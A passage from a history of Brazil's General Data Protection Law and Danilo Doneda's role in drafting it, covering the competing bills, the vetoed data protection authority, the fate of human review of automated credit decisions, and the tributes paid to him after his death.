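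There were two main competing bills to the government's. In the Senate, Valadares's Bill 330/2013 was moving forward together with Bill 181/2014. In the Chamber, Deputy Milton Monti had introduced Bill 4060/2012 four years before the government's text arrived. The Chamber joined Monti's bill with the government's and kept the older bill's number, so the LGPD formally originated as Monti's bill, although much of its wording comes from the ministry.

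In April 2018 Doneda briefed CGI.br, which he was advising, on all three bills. In his slides he presented them as similar in outline. Each was a general law with a broad definition of personal data, a set of principles, and rights of access, correction, deletion and objection. They differed in details. For example, Bill 330 would have made it compulsory to announce security breaches, while the government's bill required security from the design stage and dealt with profiling.

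The Cambridge Analytica scandal had just made data protection front-page news. A political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, collected for research. Doneda told Fachin that specialists were surprised only that it had taken so long. He described terms of use as legal defences that companies prepare in advance, mostly written so that nobody would read them, and did not accept them as real consent. He also insisted that data protection laws, unlike secrecy laws, allow data to circulate under clear rules. To people who said they had nothing to hide, he gave the example of a health insurer that refuses a customer over a genetic condition she did not know she had.

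The Chamber approved its combined text on 29 May 2018, four days after the European regulation began to apply. The Senate approved it on 10 July and changed only the wording, so it did not have to return to the Chamber. President Michel Temer signed it on 14 August but vetoed parts of it.

### The three texts compared

| | October 2015 draft | Bill 5276/2016 | Law 13.709/2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Data related to an identified or identifiable person, including location data and electronic identifiers linked to a person | Same | Same core definition, without the examples |
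| Principles | Nine, plus good faith | Nine, plus good faith; purpose also rules out later incompatible use | Ten, plus good faith; adds accountability |
| Legal bases | Nine | Nine | Ten; adds protection of credit |
| Public sector | Own chapter; transfers to private bodies only for delegated public tasks | No consent needed for official duties; more transparency; a data protection officer always required | Own chapter; more exceptions for transfers to private bodies |
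| Authority | Unnamed "competent body" and an advisory council | Same | Creation vetoed in August 2018; ANPD created that December |

The texts are close, and most of the differences favour companies. Credit bureaus got their own legal basis for processing data. They had also objected that the rule requiring processing to match people's "legitimate expectations" was subjective, and proposed that processing match the purposes stated to people instead. The law's principle of adequacy uses almost exactly their wording, though other groups may have asked for the same thing. The law still mentions legitimate expectations in its article on legitimate interest, but that article no longer requires companies to anonymise data where possible or to offer people an effective way to object. Biometric data remained classified as sensitive, which the bureaus had opposed.

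A change of a few words to the rule on profiling may matter more. Suppose an advertising network assigns a random number to the browser on a woman's phone but does not know her name. Over several weeks, it records that she visits pages about pregnancy and that her phone is an expensive model. It concludes that she is pregnant and not very sensitive to price, and an online shop uses this profile to show her a higher price for a pram.

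Under the October draft and the bill, the network could first argue that the number belongs to a device. Both texts covered electronic identifiers only when they were linked to a person, which Monteiro and Bioni read as an identified person. But article 13 of the draft added that data used to build a particular person's behavioural profile could count as personal "even if not identified", and Doneda's slides describe the bill as having the same rule. Once the data counted as personal, the network would need a legal basis, the woman could ask to see the profile, and the ban on discriminatory processing would apply to the price. Monteiro and Bioni gave price discrimination as an example of what the rule would cover.

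Article 12, paragraph 2 of the law keeps the sentence but changes its ending to "if identified". The network can now argue that the paragraph does not apply because it never identified her. The data may still be personal, because the law's general definition also covers people who are *identifiable*. She is identifiable if she logs in to the shop, or if the network could link the number to her name with reasonable effort. The change matters most when nobody can realistically find out who she is but the profile still affects what she pays. It also makes the paragraph largely redundant, since data about an identified person were already personal under the general definition.

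### The missing authority

Doneda told Fachin that people cannot supervise the use of their data on their own, because they cannot enter a company and look, and they feel no pain when someone misuses a record. He wanted a public body that could inspect and fine. The 2010 draft had provided for an autonomous council. The October 2015 text instead gave rule-making and sanctioning powers to a "competent body" without creating or identifying it. The new National Council for Data Protection and Privacy could only study, advise and suggest. The justice minister would appoint its 15 members, seven of them chosen by the federal executive. Luciano's summary of the seminar describes this council as the new independent authority, but the draft's articles do not support that.

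Senators had a constitutional reason for leaving the authority out of their own bills, since only the president may propose a law that creates a federal administrative body. Aloysio Nunes Ferreira, who reported on Bill 330, explained this in a report included in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 31ª Reunião* (2015). He considered an authority essential and hoped that the government would include one in its own bill. The government's bill also lacked one, although the restriction did not apply to it. In slides for CGI.br in April 2018, Doneda wrote that none of the three bills created an authority and that Bill 5276 depended on one.

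Congress then wrote an authority into the final text. Temer vetoed the articles creating it on the constitutional ground that Ferreira had identified three years earlier. In December 2018 he created the ANPD by provisional measure as part of the president's office, so it lacked the independence that the drafters had insisted on. A 2022 law gave it separate legal status, and Law 15.352 of 2026 made it a regulatory agency.

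## Doneda's commentary after the law passed and its later fate, 2018–2026

After the LGPD passed, Doneda went back to explaining data protection to other lawyers. He revised his 2006 book to cover the new law and helped edit a large reference work on it. He also sat on two official bodies, one advising on data protection and the other drafting rules for artificial intelligence.

### The revised book and the treatise

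The second edition of *Da privacidade à proteção de dados pessoais* appeared in 2019 with a new subtitle, "foundations of the General Data Protection Law". The subtitle presents a theory that Doneda had finished in 2004 as the basis of a law passed fourteen years later. The theory does fit the law on consent. Valim explains that Doneda refused to treat consent as a contract, which a party cannot normally abandon at will, and that this would justify the LGPD's rule that people can revoke consent without conditions. Doneda also rejected general authorisations and opposed extending a person's consent to uses she had not been told about.

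In the new edition, Doneda also discussed why he thought the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had encouraged other countries to legislate. He pointed to the Union's economic weight and its rules on sending data to countries without adequate protection. This is compatible with Zanatta's view that Brazil did not closely copy the regulation, because European pressure may help explain why Congress acted in 2018 even though much of the law's wording was older. By August 2026, the obstacle to foreign data transfers that Doneda had described to senators in 2014 had shrunk. João Brant, the president's communications secretary, told a Senate session that the adequacy decision between Brazil and the European Union had created the world's largest area of safe data circulation (Senado Federal, *108ª Sessão Especial*, 2026).

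The reference work *Tratado de proteção de dados pessoais* came out in March 2021. Doneda edited it with Laura Schertel Mendes, the constitutional lawyer Ingo Wolfgang Sarlet and the civil lawyer Otavio Luiz Rodrigues Jr. According to IDP's *Diretores do CEDIS coordenam importante obra sobre proteção de dados pessoais* (2021), the first part covers history, theory and constitutional law, the second analyses the LGPD, and the third deals with current problems such as elections, health and migration. The institute also credits Doneda and Mendes with leadership in every phase of the law's making. This is not an independent assessment, because both were directors of a research centre at IDP.

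Mendes, Doneda and colleagues (2023) expanded the treatise to 39 chapters in its second edition. Doneda wrote the opening chapter, a historical overview of data protection, and another on the ANPD and its advisory council. He also wrote a chapter with Mauricio Barreto and Bethânia Almeida on the use of personal data in scientific research. The opening chapter returned to a central subject of his book, where he had argued that the principles in the Council of Europe's convention and the OECD guidelines, such as purpose, accuracy and free access, were the core questions that every legal system had to face, whatever answers it chose.

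Congress had by then made data protection an explicit fundamental right through Constitutional Amendment 115, of February 2022. Judges no longer had to derive the right from other clauses, as Doneda had urged in 2007.

The treatise's second edition also has chapters on the right to an explanation, discrimination by algorithms and credit scoring, which show how far the field's attention had moved towards automated decisions. The credit scoring chapter was probably new, since neither of its writers appears in IDP's 2021 list of contributors.

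### One refused loan under each version of the rule

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on her bank's website. She lives in a poor district but earns much more than her neighbours. Everything in her file is correct, but the bank's scoring program weighs her address heavily and rejects her application within seconds.

The usual data protection rights do little for her, because she can read the file but has nothing in it to correct. She needs someone to reconsider the decision. Doneda seems to have seen this difference. In his April 2018 slides for CGI.br, he listed the right to a review of fully automated decisions and the right to know the main elements and criteria behind them under the heading "beyond data protection". He did not explain the heading in the slides, but he probably meant that access and correction apply to the record, while these two rights apply to what an organisation does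 with it.

The 2010 draft limited decisions based only on automated profiling, much as the European directive of 1995 did. By October 2015 the ministry had replaced this limit with a right to request a review. A bank could then let its program decide every application and review a decision only when a customer asked. Bill 5276/2016 kept that approach. Neither text specified who should carry out the review, or whether it had to be a person.

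Congress added the words "by a natural person", and President Temer signed them into law in August 2018 as part of article 20. The article expressly covers decisions that define someone's credit profile. A company must also give clear and adequate information about its criteria and procedures if the person asks, but it can withhold trade secrets. If it withholds them, the national authority may audit the system for discrimination.

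Temer removed the words "by a natural person" after four months, in the December 2018 provisional measure that created the ANPD. When Congress converted the measure into law in 2019, it tried to restore human review in a separate paragraph. The ANPD would have set the details, taking into account the type and size of the organisation or the volume of data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph that July. Congress later overturned some of his other vetoes to the same law, but not this one.

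| Version | What the refused applicant could do |
|---|---|
| Draft of November 2010 | Object that the bank had relied only on an automated profile; ask for the logic and criteria |
| October 2015 draft and Bill 5276/2016 | Ask for a review, by a person or a program, and for the criteria |
| Article 20 as signed in August 2018 | Ask for a review by a person |
| Provisional measure of December 2018 | Ask for a review, which the bank could leave to another program |
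| Paragraph passed by Congress in 2019 and vetoed | Ask for a review by a person, on terms set by the authority |
| Article 20 in force since September 2020 | Same as under the provisional measure |

Article 20 took effect only in September 2020, so the guarantee of human review never applied to any loan. The applicant can still ask why the bank refused her, but if the bank responds by running the same program on the same correct data, she will get the same answer.

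All the versions since 2015 are also limited to decisions made *solely* by automated means. If a bank employee approves each refusal with a click, the bank can argue that a person made the decision and that article 20 does not apply. A court might reject that argument if the employee looked only at the score, but the applicant would first have to find out how the bank makes these decisions.

### Doneda's views on algorithms

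Doneda and three co-authors took up the same problem in *Considerações iniciais sobre inteligência artificial, ética e autonomia pessoal*, an article published in late 2018 (Doneda, Mendes and colleagues, 2018). The article does not discuss article 20, and they last consulted their online sources in July 2018, before Temer signed the law. It therefore shows their views on automated decisions in general, but not Doneda's view of the later deletion.

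Its starting point is close to that of his 2006 book. Banks, shops and public bodies now deal with most people at a distance and so know them only through data. Data or a program that misrepresents someone affects how others judge her and how she sees herself. She can also lose opportunities, which restricts her autonomy, and people in similar situations can receive unequal treatment.

The article describes two ways an algorithm can discriminate. If it learns from data on prejudiced past decisions, it will repeat the prejudice. Its method can also discriminate, because it judges individuals by the group it puts them in, and even a statistically sound model will be wrong about people who differ from their group. The German jurist Gabriele Britz called this "injustice by generalisation". The article's example is a borrower who earns more than her neighbours, like the woman refused a loan above.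 Better data would not necessarily help her, since the model may be right about most people at her address.

Seemingly harmless information can count against people. The German credit bureau SCHUFA lowered the ratings of people who asked to see their own data because it had found that they were more likely to default. This penalised consumers for using a legal right, and German legislators banned the practice in 2009. In the United States, a credit card company cut a successful Black businessman's credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. Its letter told him that he had recently shopped at places popular with customers who had poor credit histories. Doneda and colleagues call this discrimination by proxy because they think the shops stood in for race. The letter alone does not prove that, but it shows why removing race from a program's inputs may not be enough to prevent discrimination.

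The SCHUFA case also shows that explaining a criterion does not settle whether it is fair. The bureau could have stated its criterion truthfully, and its statistics may have been correct, but the objection was that nobody should lose credit for asking to see a file.

The article is less firm about remedies. It calls for transparency, correct data and a chance for people to take part in decisions about them. Following a 2018 paper on robotics, it also warns against handing important tasks over completely when people ought to supervise the system or correct its errors afterwards. It notes a trend in law and scholarship towards keeping humans involved in decision-making, but concludes that nobody can yet specify concretely how or in which situations to do so, and it stops short of requiring human review of every automated decision.

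The article recommends that companies use ethics frameworks, alongside regulation, for matters the law does not settle. This is in some tension with what Doneda told the Senate in 2014, when he responded to companies' assurances of good behaviour by saying that they had power and merely chose not to use it. Joint authorship may explain part of the difference. One co-author, Norberto de Andrade, was then a privacy and public policy specialist at Facebook, but the article does not show who wrote which part.

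The four were also sceptical about giving robots legal personality, an idea the European Parliament had raised in 2017. They pointed out that its main purpose was to compensate people injured by robots, and asked whether insurance might do this better.

### Should a person have to review the decision?

Bolsonaro argued in his veto message that human review of every automated decision would make the business models of many companies unworkable, especially start-ups. He said it would also disrupt credit analysis and reduce the supply of credit, affecting inflation and monetary policy. The message included no figures. Human review could still be a real cost for a small online lender, which may handle thousands of applications with very few staff.

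The banks also objected, as Leandro Vilain had told senators in 2014, that an employee who applies the same rules as the program will reach the same result. People can also be more biased than software. Doneda and colleagues cite research suggesting that algorithms can improve the selection of job applicants by assessing qualities that individual recruiters tend to judge by their prejudices.

The case of the woman who was refused a loan is a good test of Vilain's argument. He is right, and the review is a waste of time, if the employee may only check that the program ran correctly. But the review can change the result if the employee may look at her payslips and decide that her address is a poor guide to her income. So a right to human review does little good unless the reviewer has the authority and the time to depart from the score.

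The argument about cost is weaker than it looks, because Article 20 requires a review only when someone asks for one, and many refused applicants will not. The paragraph that Bolsonaro vetoed would also have let the authority adapt the duty to an organisation's size, so a start-up could have faced lighter requirements than a national bank. There was a reasonable case for limiting human review to decisions with serious consequences, but the veto removed the requirement entirely. An automated second check can still catch a technical fault or use newer data, but it is much less likely to help someone whose data were correct from the start.

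### The Council and the AI commission

Doneda joined the first National Council for the Protection of Personal Data and Privacy, the ANPD's advisory body. The law gives it 23 members from government, business, unions, universities and civil society. It can propose guidelines, commission studies and assess national policy, but it cannot fine a company or order a bank to reconsider a loan. The independent council that he and the other drafters proposed in 2010 would have had the power to impose penalties.

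In 2022 he also joined an 18-member Senate commission of jurists that drafted rules on artificial intelligence, with Mendes as rapporteur. Its task was to replace several existing bills with a single text. Doneda died in December 2022, days before the commission delivered its report.

The commission proposed to bring back human review in a broader form. People could ask for an explanation of an AI system's decision, prediction or recommendation, and could contest it. If it had significant effects on them, they could also ask for human intervention or review. An organisation could avoid this only by proving that human review was impossible, and would then have to provide another effective way to re-examine the decision. Because the proposal covered predictions and recommendations, a bank could not avoid it by having an employee confirm the program's score. The draft also listed credit scoring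 as a high-risk use.

The woman who was refused a loan could therefore have asked for a person to look at her case. The whole commission wrote the draft, so Doneda's membership does not show that he proposed the clause or meant it as an answer to the 2019 veto. The clause goes further than the 2018 article, which left open when a human should be involved.

The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced the commission's text as Bill 2338/2023. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024. It gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, but makes that right depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. On 10 August 2026 the bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies. Brant told the Senado Federal session that it was waiting for a report from Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro. Until Congress passes the bill, article 20 of the LGPD remains the general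 rule for a refused loan.

### Credit after his death

The most official tribute to Doneda is Law 15.254 of 2025, which created National Data Protection Day. Senator Eduardo Gomes had planned to hold it on 14 August, the anniversary of the LGPD. Doneda died while the bill was in Congress, and legislators moved the day to 17 July, his birthday. Brazil first marked it in 2026, and the Senate held a special session for it that August.

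The speakers described his role in different ways. Gomes called him a collaborator on the draft bill and one of its main promoters. Fabrício da Mota Alves, a former member of the data protection council, said he had helped write it. Bruno Bioni, who worked on the treatise with him, gave him the most credit, calling him the law's great architect. In a photo caption in *Senado celebra primeiro Dia Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (2026), Senado Notícias called him one of the people who conceived the law, but got his first name wrong.

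These descriptions are good evidence of his reputation but poor evidence of who drafted the law or any article in it, because the speakers also made mistakes about better-documented facts. Gomes said that he had been the LGPD's rapporteur in the Senate, but Ricardo Ferraço held that role in 2018. Gomes entered the Senate only in 2019, when he chaired the joint committee on the provisional measure that created the ANPD. Another speaker named Deputy Fred Linhares as rapporteur of the bill that became the LGPD, but Linhares had reported on the bill for the commemorative day. Mendes credited Gomes with proposing the AI bill, which Pacheco had proposed.

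They are more useful as evidence of what his colleagues thought he stood for. Mendes spoke of his writings and of the network of researchers and activists he had built, which she said had helped pass Brazil's 2025 law protecting children online. Bioni recalled that Doneda did not want data protection to become a right for the elite. In the Senado Federal record, Alves warned that a significant part of the population still had not heard of the LGPD.

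Academic tributes also connect Doneda with the consumer lawyers among whom the first draft took shape. Marques and Martins (2024) paid tribute to him in *A proteção dos dados pessoais, o mundo digital e o pioneirismo*, although the "pioneirismo" in the full title refers to the Consumer Protection Code.
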